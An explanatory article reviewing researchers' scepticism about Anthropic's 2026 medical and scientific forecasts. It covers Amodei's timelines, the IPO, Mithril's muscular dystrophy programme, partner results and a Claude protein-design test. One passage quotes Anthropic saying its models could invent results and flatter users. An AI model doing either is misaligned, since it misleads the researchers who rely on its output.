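# Nature's report on researchers' scepticism about Anthropic's science plans

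## What did Nature report about Anthropic's science plans?

In November 2026 the journal Nature reported that many researchers are sceptical about the science plans of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude artificial intelligence (AI) models. Anthropic was then selling shares to the public for the first time, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told investors that cancer, Alzheimer's disease and other major illnesses would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. The company also has projects in biology and mathematics. The researchers considered these plans too ambitious and unrealistic, and many also said that the race to build extremely powerful AI models could bring serious dangers.

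This account of Nature's report comes second-hand from Alto Adige's *Ricercatori scettici sugli ambiziosi programmi scientifici di Anthropic*, a short article the Italian newspaper published around 20 November, just after Anthropic's shares began trading. Alto Adige gives neither the headline nor the author of Nature's piece. The only researcher it names is Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, who fears the share sale could make it harder for Anthropic to slow down when it should. The newspaper says numerous researchers and entrepreneurs think the timetable for drugs is impossible, but it names none of them. It lists mathematics among the things researchers doubt and biology among the fields Anthropic is entering, but gives no argument about either.

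It is also unclear how much of the Italian article comes from Nature. Alto Adige expressly credits the journal with only one sentence, the general one about unrealistic plans and a risky race. The rest, including Barez's remark, has no separate credit, so Barez may have spoken to Nature or to someone else. The translation does seem reliable where it can be checked against English. Kalinic's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* quotes Amodei's promise in English, and the Italian has the same four kinds of illness and the same deadline. This comparison doesn't show what Alto Adige left out.

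### Anthropic, Claude and the share sale

Former researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021 because they were concerned that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. They released Claude in early 2023. Claude is now a family of models that includes a chatbot and the programming tool Claude Code. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Claude is the company's main source of income. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up 1,300% in a year.

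Much of the scientific work at issue uses Claude as an AI agent, a model that plans and carries out many steps of a task by itself using software tools. For example, it might search a database, write a program to analyse the results, and then decide what to look at next. Anthropic also runs a wet lab (a laboratory for physical experiments on cells, molecules or organisms) in San Francisco. The company needs the lab to test whether molecules that a model proposes as useful actually are.

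Science has been among Anthropic's stated aims since well before the share sale. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing our Science Blog* described faster scientific progress as a core part of the company's mission and looked forward to decades of progress within a few years. But science is not yet much of a business for Anthropic. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the financial research firm Morningstar, told CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* that programming is the best-proven use of Anthropic's models, followed by cybersecurity and then financial and legal research. Khan thinks the company has not figured out how its work on medicine will make money. The researchers' doubts are therefore almost entirely about Anthropic's possible future business rather than its current products.

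The share sale was Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It was the largest IPO ever, passing the $75 billion record that Elon Musk's SpaceX set in June. Anthropic sold 956 million shares at $83 each and its seven founders sold about 23 million more, for a total of roughly $81 billion. Planned private sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bring the total to more than $107 billion.

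Trading began on 19 November 2026. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. Reports differ on the company's value at the close. WGCU puts its value at the offer price at around $1.5 trillion, and a 17% rise would take that to about $1.75 trillion. *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), an AFP report carried in The Standard, gives $1.5 trillion at the offer price and $1.3 trillion at the close. Those two AFP figures cannot be based on the same number of shares, since the share price rose. The $1.75 trillion figure is more consistent with that rise.

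### What "many researchers" means

The report on Anthropic is a news article written by Nature's journalists, not one of the peer-reviewed research papers the journal is best known for. It involved no experiment or data collection. "Many researchers" refers to people a reporter interviewed or quoted, and Alto Adige gives no count of them and mentions no poll.

Nature does sometimes run surveys. In May 2025 it published the answers of 5,229 researchers around the world to questions about using AI to write scientific papers. Il Bo Live's *Uno studio scientifico scritto da ChatGPT è scienza o frode?* reports that about 90% thought it acceptable to let AI polish a text and 65% had never used it in writing a paper. People with strong feelings may be more likely to reply, which could skew the results, but a survey still shows how common a view was among those who answered. A news report that quoted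 ten sceptics wouldn't show whether most of their field agreed with them or only a vocal minority.

Coverage of researchers' views depends heavily on whom reporters ask and what they ask. When Anthropic released Claude Science, a workspace that joins more than 60 scientific databases and computing tools, Northeastern University's news service put two questions to eight of the university's scientists. The resulting article, *Researchers say Anthropic's release of Claude Science will help speed up drug discovery* (Poltorak, 2026), appeared in June 2026. Its headline has the same form as the November one about sceptical researchers, but it is optimistic.

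The two headlines can both be true. A chemist may find that Claude Science saves a week on a literature review and still think it absurd to expect an end to heart disease by 2036. Early users who spoke to The Scientist had roughly this mixed view of the product, though their experience doesn't show whether a decade is enough. They liked being able to see where its information came from, and its AI-led papers drew on a much wider body of academic work. But they had to check it for mistakes, and it could not read papers behind a paywall. One of them, Lecoq, thought human reviewers were better at connecting ideas that might not have been in the model's training data.

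A report like Nature's can establish that people with relevant knowledge have doubts and, where it prints their reasons, what those reasons are. The reasons are more useful than the number of doubters because readers can test a single drug developer's explanation of which step takes years and why a computer cannot shorten it, but they can't test "Many researchers find it unrealistic." The Italian account preserves the verdict but very little of the reasoning, so the reasoning has to come from other sources, which offered plenty of it in the same weeks.

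### Three different doubts

The report mixes three largely unrelated complaints: that Anthropic's timetable for curing disease is impossible, that its scientific results are oversold, and that the race to build very powerful AI is dangerous.

More named people complained about the timetable than about anything else, and many of them were from the drug industry rather than universities. Constantin (2026) reported in *Can AI cure cancer?* that doctors and Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the timetable impossible. Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, wrote that meeting it would be amazing but that he thinks it unlikely. Kalinic reports that Ricks doubted it because most of biology is still unmapped and proof in human patients is the slowest part of the work.

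Before researchers test a possible drug in people, they do preclinical work, including tests in animals. They then run clinical trials in people, usually in three phases of increasing size. AI can shorten the search for a promising molecule, but it has much less effect on how long researchers must follow patients to learn whether a treatment keeps them alive.

Several outlets presented the words "complete BS", used by Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, as a reply to Amodei. According to Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren't buying It*, Leiden was recalling a conversation with an unnamed technology leader who had claimed that AI would cure 90% of human disease in seven years, which is close to Amodei's claim but not the same. Pascal Soriot of AstraZeneca was milder, saying that disease and biology are complicated and that talk of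 AI curing cancer is "a little bit of a jump".

Drug executives know the process better than almost anyone, but they have a motive to play down Anthropic because its success might displace their companies. They are also buying the technology themselves, however, which makes their doubts about the boldest claims for it fairly credible. Eli Lilly gives its staff access to Claude under a partnership with Anthropic, and AstraZeneca recently agreed to pay $40 million up front to Insitro, an AI biotechnology company, for help in finding heart and weight-loss drugs. Leiden calls AI useful as a scientist's copilot. The executives agree that AI helps but dispute the date and scale of what Amodei promises.

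Some scientists expect AI to help a lot. Neerav Kaushal, who works on AI and molecular biology at Michigan Technological University, told CBS News that AI offers "directional speed", meaning that it gets researchers down the mountain faster and also into the right valley. If Kaushal is right, fewer trials would be wasted on drugs that were never going to work. That would be a big gain, but it would not make any one trial shorter, so it answers only part of the objection.

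The charge of overselling concerns results that Anthropic has already announced. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude agents had found an unusual enzyme system in the genetic code of viruses, and Amodei wrote that it might represent a new way of editing genes. Experts outside the project told Scripps News, for its article *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that the finding was early and incremental. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but said that they do not demonstrate gene editing. The work had also not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but that is a weak criticism on its own because biologists routinely release papers as preprints, before peer review. Engelhart's point is stronger because the announcement invited people to imagine more than the experiments had shown.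 Amodei did hedge, though, by writing that the company "suspects" a new mechanism.

Evidence can settle this kind of doubt fairly soon. Laboratory work will show what the enzymes do, whereas nobody can fully test a promise about the next decade until most of the decade has passed. Checking can be even quicker in mathematics, because a computer program can verify every step of a proof written in the right form. Once a program has done so, the result is known to be correct, and any complaint about overselling has to be about credit or importance.

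Two of the criticisms concern danger and don't claim that Claude is bad at science. Barez found it ironic that a company that had proposed slowing down would then go public. Amodei had called on the industry to "slow the pace" only two months earlier, on 12 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. The other criticism is a public statement mentioned by Alto Adige, apparently the one that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published on the eve of trading. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* describes it as an attack on the company's safety record.

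People who hold this view often think AI will be more capable than the drug executives do. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, told AFP that AI systems which build their own successors could compress decades of AI research into months, with highly dangerous systems possible by the end of 2027. His forecast is similar to the hope on Anthropic's science blog of decades of scientific progress in a few years, but it alarms him because he takes the company's ambitions seriously. Soriot is unmoved because he doesn't think problems in biology will be solved so easily.

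One person can consistently hold both views. AI research happens largely on computers, so a system that improves itself doesn't have to wait for clinical trials, and AI might become dangerous quickly even if medicine still advances slowly. But grouping critics like Coxon with critics like Soriot as sceptics of Anthropic combines people who disagree about how powerful AI will be. Evidence that Claude can do first-rate research would weaken the charge of overselling, but it wouldn't shorten clinical trials, and it would give those who fear the race more reason to worry.

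## What exactly has Anthropic promised?

The argument over Anthropic's timetable is mostly about one sentence in a video from November 2026. By then Amodei had been making forecasts about medicine for two years. The forecasts differ in what they predict, what date they count from and how sure he sounds, so a critic of the video and a defender of his earlier writing may not disagree.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "cure". It can mean that researchers have found a treatment that works, that regulators have approved it, or that the disease has stopped being a serious problem, which may happen much later. Hepatitis C shows how long this can take. Amodei's father died of it a few years before drugs such as sofosbuvir became available. Those drugs cure about 95% of patients, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*.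 Regulators approved them more than a decade ago, yet hepatitis C is still common because many infected people never get a diagnosis or treatment. Amodei has forecast both that AI will find cures and that diseases will disappear, and the first is a much weaker claim.

### The 2024 essay and its conditions

Amodei gave the fullest version in October 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century".

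The 5 to 10 years begin once "powerful AI" exists, not in 2024. Amodei uses that term for a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone for days or weeks and direct laboratory experiments through a computer. It would run as millions of copies, each perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought such a system could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and he set aside the question of timing for the rest of the essay.

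He reasons that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, arguably produce more than half of all progress in biology. Examples include gene editing with CRISPR, cheap genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks these discoveries depend mainly on talent, because the same few researchers often make several of them and because many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria naturally contain CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If he is right about talent, millions of expert AI researchers should make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. That would mean 50 years of progress in 5 years, or 100 years of progress in 10.

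The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, and Amodei himself calls the tenfold figure a guess. Researchers who make several big discoveries tend to have money and well-equipped laboratories, so their record doesn't show that intelligence alone was the limit. Researchers also spent much of the 25-year wait for CRISPR editing on experiments to find out what the bacterial system did.

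He was very sceptical that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, clean data are scarce, and some experiments can't start until others have finished. But he also argued that clinical trials go faster when a drug works very well.

In the essay, Amodei wrote that cutting both cancer deaths and new cases by 95% or more seemed possible, though some rare and difficult cancers might persist. He forecast prevention of Alzheimer's, but warned that existing damage might be very hard to reverse. He listed heart disease, diabetes and obesity under "improved treatment". He thought most mental illness could probably be cured, but noted that he is no expert in psychiatric disease. His boldest prediction was a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. He wrote that all of this "could very easily be wrong".

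Amodei repeated the lifespan forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he said the doubling might take as little as 5 to 10 years "if we really get this AI stuff right". He also expected AI systems to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, which suggests when he thought the 5 to 10 years would begin.

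### From caution in June to a forecast in August

Anthropic's scientific staff have usually promised less than their chief executive. In February 2026 Jonah Cool, who runs the company's life sciences partnerships, spoke to Fortune (2026) about AI agents that relieve bottlenecks in analysing and annotating data. This was a far smaller claim than those in Amodei's essay, which Cool said had inspired him. In March Anthropic wrote on its new science blog that AI's scientific abilities were in many ways "still in beta". Its models could invent results, flatter their users and get stuck on problems that a specialist would find trivial.

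Anthropic held a science event in San Francisco in June. R&D World reports that one speaker compared science to programming, which AI had already changed permanently, and said data analysis at the computer was holding research up. But Anthropic made only a limited commitment about its own drug research. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, said the company would do preclinical work in areas that traditional drug companies did not find financially attractive, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program*. Preclinical work comes before human trials, so Anthropic could keep this promise without any patient receiving a new drug. The company did not name the diseases, as exploringchatgpt points out in *Dr. Chatbot Will See You Now*.

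Amodei was cautious in July too. He told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years' worth of scientific progress every year, IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports. He blamed the limits of current models, researchers' ability to use them and the infrastructure around research. Ten years of progress a year is the rate in his essay, so by his own account the compressed century had not begun.

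A month later, the investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei's warnings about AI were feeding a public backlash and that he should be a more positive advocate for his industry. Amodei replied on X on 15 August that a marketing campaign would not win back trust (The Indian Express, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*, 2026). In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he called the claim that AI will cure cancer a cliché, added that "most people think it is deceptive", and said that "actually curing cancer" would work. He accepted that AI companies, including Anthropic, had not yet delivered on their big promises.

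Critics have since held these words against Amodei, and Kalinic sets them beside the November video. They are easy to misread, because Amodei said that people find the claim deceptive, not that it is false. He made a similar forecast in the same exchange. Business Today's article of 17 August reports both the warning about marketing and the figure of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

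The vow Amodei made with the warning is more awkward for him. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that he saw "early glimmers" of what could be incredible results but would avoid empty promises until there were real accomplishments. Profile's *Кризис доверия к ИИ исправит создание лекарства от рака, заявили в Anthropic* (2026) gives a fuller text in Russian, in which he expects the first glimmers within months and incredible results within years.

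Reports differ on the date of Amodei's most quoted forecast, that "it will actually be possible to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years". CBS News, which quotes the sentence word for word, dates it to August. In the same sentence Amodei, a former biologist, conceded that this would sound crazy to ordinary people and to biologists. Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026) attributes a very similar forecast, with a similar concession, to a post of 23 September, as do the headline and summary of Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026). Amodei probably made the forecast in August, since Business Today had reported it by the 17th, and repeated it in September. The exact words could still come from the later post.

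The September post accompanied Anthropic's announcement of the unusual enzyme system that Claude agents had found in viruses. According to Sina, Amodei's forecast now depended on using AI at every stage of biomedical research and development. The Tribune's *Anthropics Claude makes biomedical breakthrough discovers novel enzyme system* quotes his new reason for confidence, which was that AI had repeatedly gone from weak to superhuman in new intellectual fields within a few years, and he believed biology was on a "similar exponential trend". This is a better reason to expect AI to become very good at biology than to expect cures on the same schedule, because clinical trials would still take years.

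The predicted dates have hardly changed since 2024. In the essay, Amodei imagined his list coming true 7 to 12 years later, or roughly 2031 to 2036, if AI developed on what he called an aggressive timeline. Counting 5 to 10 years from August 2026 gives the same period. But in 2024 he made the forecast conditional on AI arriving early, and by 2026 he believed it without that condition. He can defend the change by saying that AI did arrive early, as he had thought it might, but that is hard to reconcile with what he told STAT in July.

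### The video and the prospectus

Anthropic released its 42-minute roadshow video for investors on 10 November. In it, Amodei said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Financial Express, *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*).

This is the strongest of his forecasts. In August he wrote that cures would be possible, but a disease is a relic only when hardly anyone suffers from it. The new forecast also isn't conditional on powerful AI, and it gives four diseases the same outcome, while the essay gave them different ones. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) notes both differences. The forecast for heart disease changed the most, from better treatment to disappearance. The essay used similar language, but only to express Amodei's hope that, once today's children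 had grown up, disease would sound to them the way scurvy and smallpox sound to adults now.

He hedged a little, qualifying the deadline with "I think". Elsewhere in the video he said that humanity could create an "age of miracles" if "we do this right", which for him includes dealing with the dangers of AI. Financial Express notes that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has similarly spoken of a possible "end of disease" within the next decade.

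On the first day of trading, nine days after the video, Amodei returned to a milder claim. Mint reports that he said AI could help scientists find cures for deadly diseases years earlier. Most of the drug executives who dismissed the ten-year timetable could probably agree with that.

The prospectus is much more careful. Anthropic wrote in it that AI has the potential to speed up biology and medicine greatly, "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia". The passage, which CBS News quotes, gives no deadline. Compared with the video's list of diseases, it adds rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases and leaves out mental illness. Companies can face lawsuits over misleading statements in a prospectus, so they have good reason to write "potentially". Anthropic was already planning the share sale before Amodei's posts in August and September, and had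 submitted a confidential draft to the US regulator on 1 June.

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risks. SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250 pages in its own filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The IPO specialist Jay Ritter told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that long lists of risks are normal in these filings. The length alone therefore doesn't show that Anthropic privately doubts its plans.

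In the video, Amodei states the condition only as "if we do this right", but Anthropic explains at length in its prospectus how that condition might not be met. The company warned that AI could advance beyond its "ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", and that a serious accident with any company's advanced AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Either event could interrupt the work on which the medical forecast depends.

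None of these documents commits Anthropic to curing the diseases itself. Amodei's forecasts are about what humanity will be able to do with AI, including AI from other companies. Anthropic describes its role on its science page as improving its models, supporting outside researchers and doing some internal research in areas such as drug development. If a rival's model led to a cure for Alzheimer's in 2034, that part of Amodei's forecast would have come true even if Anthropic had nothing to do with it.

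### Mathematics

Anthropic has promised far less in mathematics than in medicine. Amodei's 2024 essay includes the ability to prove unsolved theorems in its definition of powerful AI. That ability is therefore one sign that the timeframe for his biology predictions may have begun, but he gave no date for it and named no particular problem. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote on its science blog that AI was already helping mathematicians discover new proofs, which is a claim about the present rather than a promise.

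Neither statement resembles the medical timetable, and Anthropic has set no deadline for mathematics. So if the researchers in Nature's report did call the company's mathematical plans unrealistic, it is hard to know what they meant.

### How the forecasts could fail

The medical statements differ greatly in how easily events could prove them wrong.

| Statement | Latest date | What would show that it was wrong |
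|---|---|---|
| Essay, October 2024 | Ten years after powerful AI arrives | Biology has advanced by much less than 50 years' worth |
| Post on X, August 2026 | August 2036 | Most human diseases still have no cure |
| Post on X, September 2026 | September 2036 | The same, although researchers used AI at every stage |
| Roadshow video, November 2026 | Before November 2036 | Any of the four illnesses is still a major cause of death or disability |
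| Prospectus, 2026 | None | Almost nothing, since it describes only a potential |

The essay's forecast is the hardest of the dated ones to judge. People could argue for years about whether powerful AI had arrived, and nobody can observe how far biologists would have got without it. As a practical yardstick, Amodei suggested asking what ten inventions as important as CRISPR, and fifty as important as the cancer treatment CAR-T, would achieve. His figure of 95% fewer cancer deaths is even more useful, because health agencies already count cancer deaths.

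The word "possible" leaves the August post open to interpretation. If a cure existed in 2036 but was still in clinical trials, Amodei could say he had been right, and a patient who couldn't get it would reasonably disagree. The roadshow claim is stricter. Finding a drug by 2036, or even getting it approved that year, wouldn't be enough, because doctors would also need time to treat tens of millions of people. To make heart disease a relic by then, researchers would need to have the decisive treatments several years earlier.

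## What is Anthropic doing to discover drugs?

Anthropic has no drug in human trials. Its most advanced programme, a possible treatment for a rare childhood muscular dystrophy, has reached testing in mice. Much of its other work is helping outside scientists, including those at large drug companies, find and develop drugs with Claude.

Before first testing a drug in people, developers choose a disease and a drug target, the molecule in the body (usually a protein) that the drug should act on. They then look for a molecule that acts on the target, modify it until it is potent, stable and practical to manufacture, and test it in cells and animals. Anthropic is now doing some work on each of these steps, though the evidence that Claude helps is much better for some than for others.

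### Coefficient Bio and the wet lab

By early April 2026 Anthropic had bought Coefficient Bio, a New York startup that had been working on AI for biology in secret. Muppidi and Palazzolo, in *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million*, cite a person with knowledge of the deal for the price. Anthropic has since confirmed the purchase but not the figure. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic’s $400M acquisition of Coefficient Bio signals a deeper push*, reports that Anthropic paid in stock and gained fewer than ten people, most of them former computational biologists at the drug company Genentech. At the reported price, Anthropic paid more than $40 million per person. The team joined the group that makes Anthropic's tools for the biotechnology industry, so it will probably contribute to medicines indirectly, through better software.

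Reports differ on when Anthropic's wet lab became public. A September Reuters story, which Business Standard ran as *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, reports the lab as news, citing two unnamed sources. But SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* covers a conference talk from early May. Most likely, Anthropic discussed building labs in May and confirmed in September that one was running.

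Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that the company does some experiments in its own facilities and some with outside partners, as most biotechnology companies do. A spokesperson later said that the lab is not specifically for drug discovery and declined to elaborate. The lab's existence is therefore weak evidence of a drug programme. Anthropic says that, apart from the viral enzymes announced in September, the lab's findings include the first 3D structure of a vault particle (a large, hollow particle) from prokaryotic cells, the simple cells of bacteria and their relatives. The vault structure is a finding in basic biology and is a long way from a medicine.

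The company also wants Claude to direct laboratory robots. In August it launched the Model Hardware Standard, which helps AI operate equipment. Kauderer-Abrams said this kind of automation was still in its "very early innings".

### The muscular dystrophy programmes

In June, Anthropic announced that it would do its own preclinical research and described how Claude had looked for diseases to work on. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports that Claude analysed 100 rare genetic diseases in under an hour and picked out 32 for computational screening. Researchers can use such a list to decide where to look first, but it doesn't show whether any of the 32 is treatable.

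Anthropic acquired its first drug programmes by buying Mithril Medicine in July. The company, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had one full-time employee, its founder Cody Tranbarger. Anthropic announced the deal on 27 October. Tranbarger now leads Anthropic's wider drug effort, according to NDTV's *A One-Person Startup Just Got Bought By Anthropic*.

The main programme is for LAMA2-related congenital muscular dystrophy, in which mutations affect the protein laminin-α2 and weaken the connections between muscle fibres and the surrounding tissue. Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026) explains that Mithril's candidate treatment is a bispecific antibody, an engineered protein that binds two different molecules at once. It should connect the muscle to its supporting tissue. The second programme is for alpha-dystroglycanopathy, another rare form of muscular dystrophy.

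"One-person company" is slightly misleading, because Tranbarger also had eight consultants and advisers, and 11 outside laboratories made the antibodies, measured how well they bound, and ran the cell and mouse tests. According to NDTV, the idea for the drug was his own. Claude organised contracts, logistics and experiments, and did much of the work of running the company. Mithril is therefore better evidence that Claude can help one person manage a drug programme than that it can invent a drug.

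The team went from an idea to promising mouse results in under 18 months. Infobae's *Anthropic compra empresa de una sola persona que usó Claude* (2026) reports that, at about six weeks old, seven treated mice had nearly twice the grip strength and peak triceps force of four mice given a control solution. The effect is large, but the researchers assigned treatment by litter rather than at random. They also tested the treated mice 126 to 161 days after the control mice, and the colony moved in between. Differences between litters or living conditions could explain some of the gain. The researchers called for a repeat in which both groups are tested at the same time by people who don't know which mice got the drug.

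They were also open about Claude's work. They chose one week as their best recent example. That week, Claude summarised a 341-page production report on 113 antibody constructs in under eight minutes, then recommended measuring how quickly all 113 bound. A team member rejected that, and Claude produced a plan for 89 of them in less than four minutes.

The team also reviewed six of Claude's mistakes, at least three of which reached outside laboratories in emails that people had edited and sent. In one, Claude asked for less material per tube than the laboratory needed, and the team caught it just before filling began. Claude made two other errors while checking production data, and nobody noticed them for more than four days. These are ordinary mistakes that a busy human project manager might make, but human review, at least as this team practised it, let a fair number through.

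Mithril aims to choose its formal drug candidates in 2027. If the work keeps going well, Anthropic expects one to be ready for human trials as early as late 2028. The second programme would be ready for trials in 2029 at the earliest.

### Work with other drug developers

Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) names six organisations that its scientists have worked with over several months. Together, the organisations cover most of the stages leading to a first trial.

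The Column Group, an investment firm, is setting up a company called Pleiades that will use Claude to help choose drug targets. It has assessed 45 pairings of a target and a disease so far. Divergence Labs is further along with its plan for a food-allergy drug that strips an antibody called IgE from immune cells. Claude produced about 35,000 designs for the drug in roughly a month. Qazinform's *Anthropic reports early progress in using Claude to accelerate drug development* says early tests found three designs that bound IgE and 20 that could detach it. Three of those 20 appeared to beat a standard medicine in the detachment test.

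BigHat Biosciences used Claude to improve two of its antibody fragments. Its laboratory made and tested about 1,010 variants in ten weeks. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs*, the best variant of the cancer-targeting fragment bound more than ten times as tightly as the original and stayed stable at temperatures 18°C higher. Six scientists at Generate Biomedicines used Claude Code to shorten part of the genetic instructions for a CAR-T therapy, which modifies a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. Cells with the shortened part made roughly ten times as many cancer-detecting receptors and killed more cancer cells in the laboratory.

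These are real gains in molecules and cells, but it is hard to tell how much Claude contributed. BigHat already combined AI with an automated laboratory, and the reports don't include an estimate of what its scientists would have achieved in the same ten weeks without Claude.

The clearest comparison comes from paperwork at Enveda, where some chemists had spent up to 75% of their time on documents. Claude reviewed 1,061 pages of manufacturing records and found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found, plus seven more. This cut the time people spent checking from over 25 hours to under three. The newest partner, Bristol Myers Squibb, uses Claude to assess plans for an early clinical trial.

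Anthropic's *Claude for Life Sciences* describes an AI for Science programme that gives leading researchers free credits to run Claude on high-impact projects. The company also awards grants and works with universities and research institutes.

### One task in Claude Science

MedCity News reports that a researcher can give Claude Science, Anthropic's workspace for scientists, a single instruction, such as screening for a promising compound, and it runs the analysis and returns results. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a smaller job in enough detail to follow.

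After chemists make a molecule, they have to check that it is the right one and that it is pure. They often check identity with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which gives a series of peaks. A peak's position shows what a hydrogen atom is attached to, and its size shows how many hydrogens it represents. They measure purity with LC-MS, which separates the sample into its components and weighs the molecules in each.

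Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a contract laboratory's raw files for one routine sample. In a short request, Anthropic asked Claude to process the signal in the NMR file, show the spectrum and measure its peaks. Claude had none of the instrument makers' software, and the LC-MS file was in an undocumented format. Claude worked out how the LC-MS file stored its data and confirmed the reading by reproducing the instrument's totals for all 2,664 scans. This job needed no scientific database.

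Claude returned the NMR results in 23 minutes and the LC-MS results in 19, working on both at once. It listed 18 peaks, and its hydrogen counts closely matched the laboratory's. It put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. It noted that this kind of LC-MS instrument gives a molecule's mass only to the nearest whole unit.

Four of the peaks were broad, and Claude suggested that they came from hydrogens attached to nitrogen or oxygen. To test this, it proposed adding heavy water to the sample, which makes such peaks shrink or vanish. Claude couldn't run the test itself, but the laboratory had done so independently. When given the file from that test, Claude first reported that all four peaks had disappeared, then checked its work and corrected the number to two.

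It is less clear how much time this saves. Anthropic says the analysis typically takes a chemist half an hour to an hour per sample, but the laboratory's records show only about two minutes of hands-on work per NMR spectrum. The finished report arrived four days after the first measurement, largely because samples wait in a queue. For routine samples, the main benefit may therefore be less waiting rather than much less work. People still had to make the compound and run it through the instruments, and the result doesn't show whether the compound would do anything useful in a cell.

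### The protein-design experiment

Anthropic's most informative published test concerns an earlier step, finding a molecule that binds to a target. Many drugs work by binding to a protein and blocking or activating it. Anthropic asked Claude to design minibinders, small proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how Claude designed proteins to bind to 16 target proteins. For each target, Claude received little more than the protein's name, its number in the UniProt database and the organism it comes from. Working in Claude Science, Claude researched the target and chose which part of the protein's surface to aim for. It ran publicly available AI models to propose protein shapes and find amino-acid sequences that would fold into them, then used other models to predict whether each design would bind.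 Claude improved the best candidates, discarded any that resembled known proteins, and delivered a ranked list of 30 designs per target.

People chose the targets, approved access requests and restarted crashed sessions, but took no part in the design decisions. Claude had 48 hours and $50,000 of computing when it worked on 14 targets at once, and 24 hours and $10,000 when it worked on a single target.

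Two outside laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins and measured their binding without knowing which model had designed them or how Claude had ranked them. One target clumped and gave no usable data, which left 1,320 designs against 15 targets. Of these designs, 354 bound, and Claude had at least one success on 14 of the 15 targets.

| Model and format | Designs tested | Designs that bound | Hit rate |
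|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, many targets at once | 390 | 88 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, many targets at once | 390 | 104 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 450 | 158 | 35.1% |
| Opus 4.8, one target at a time (two targets only) | 90 | 4 | 4.4% |

In its summary, Anthropic gives a range of 22% to 35% and compares it with the 10% to 15% it calls typical today. The range excludes the last row, which covers two targets that were difficult for Opus 4.8. One was TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, and even four successes there are notable because Mythos Preview had none.

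The 10 to 15% figure comes from overall success rates in a public database of protein designs. It is a useful benchmark but not a controlled comparison, because the database pools designs from many groups whose tools, budgets and mix of targets were not matched to Claude's. Mythos Preview may have done better on single targets because it could work on one target at a time, but it also had 2.8 times the computing budget per target.

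RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, allows a better comparison. In an open competition Adaptyv Bio had run for it, 9 of 245 designs bound, while 28 of Claude's 90 did. The laboratory also remade the winning entry and tested it alongside Claude's designs, and Claude's best bound more than ten times as tightly. This is strong evidence of skill at the task. On four of six competition targets, a higher share of Claude's designs bound than of the competitors'. But non-experts also entered these competitions, and Claude's reading list contained reports or results from four of the competitions, including RBX1's. Adaptyv Bio concluded that Claude had matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks.

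Much of the expertise came from outside Claude. Claude followed a protocol of about 16,000 words that set out what an expert designer knows, and Anthropic had revised the parts on managing long runs until they worked reliably. The specialist models produced the designs and did most of the evaluation. Claude's rankings were clearly better than chance, and 49% of its first choices in the three main sets of runs bound to their targets. But the rankings were no better than the prediction score Claude had largely based them on. Claude mainly contributed the ability to run the whole process, which usually takes specialists days or weeks.

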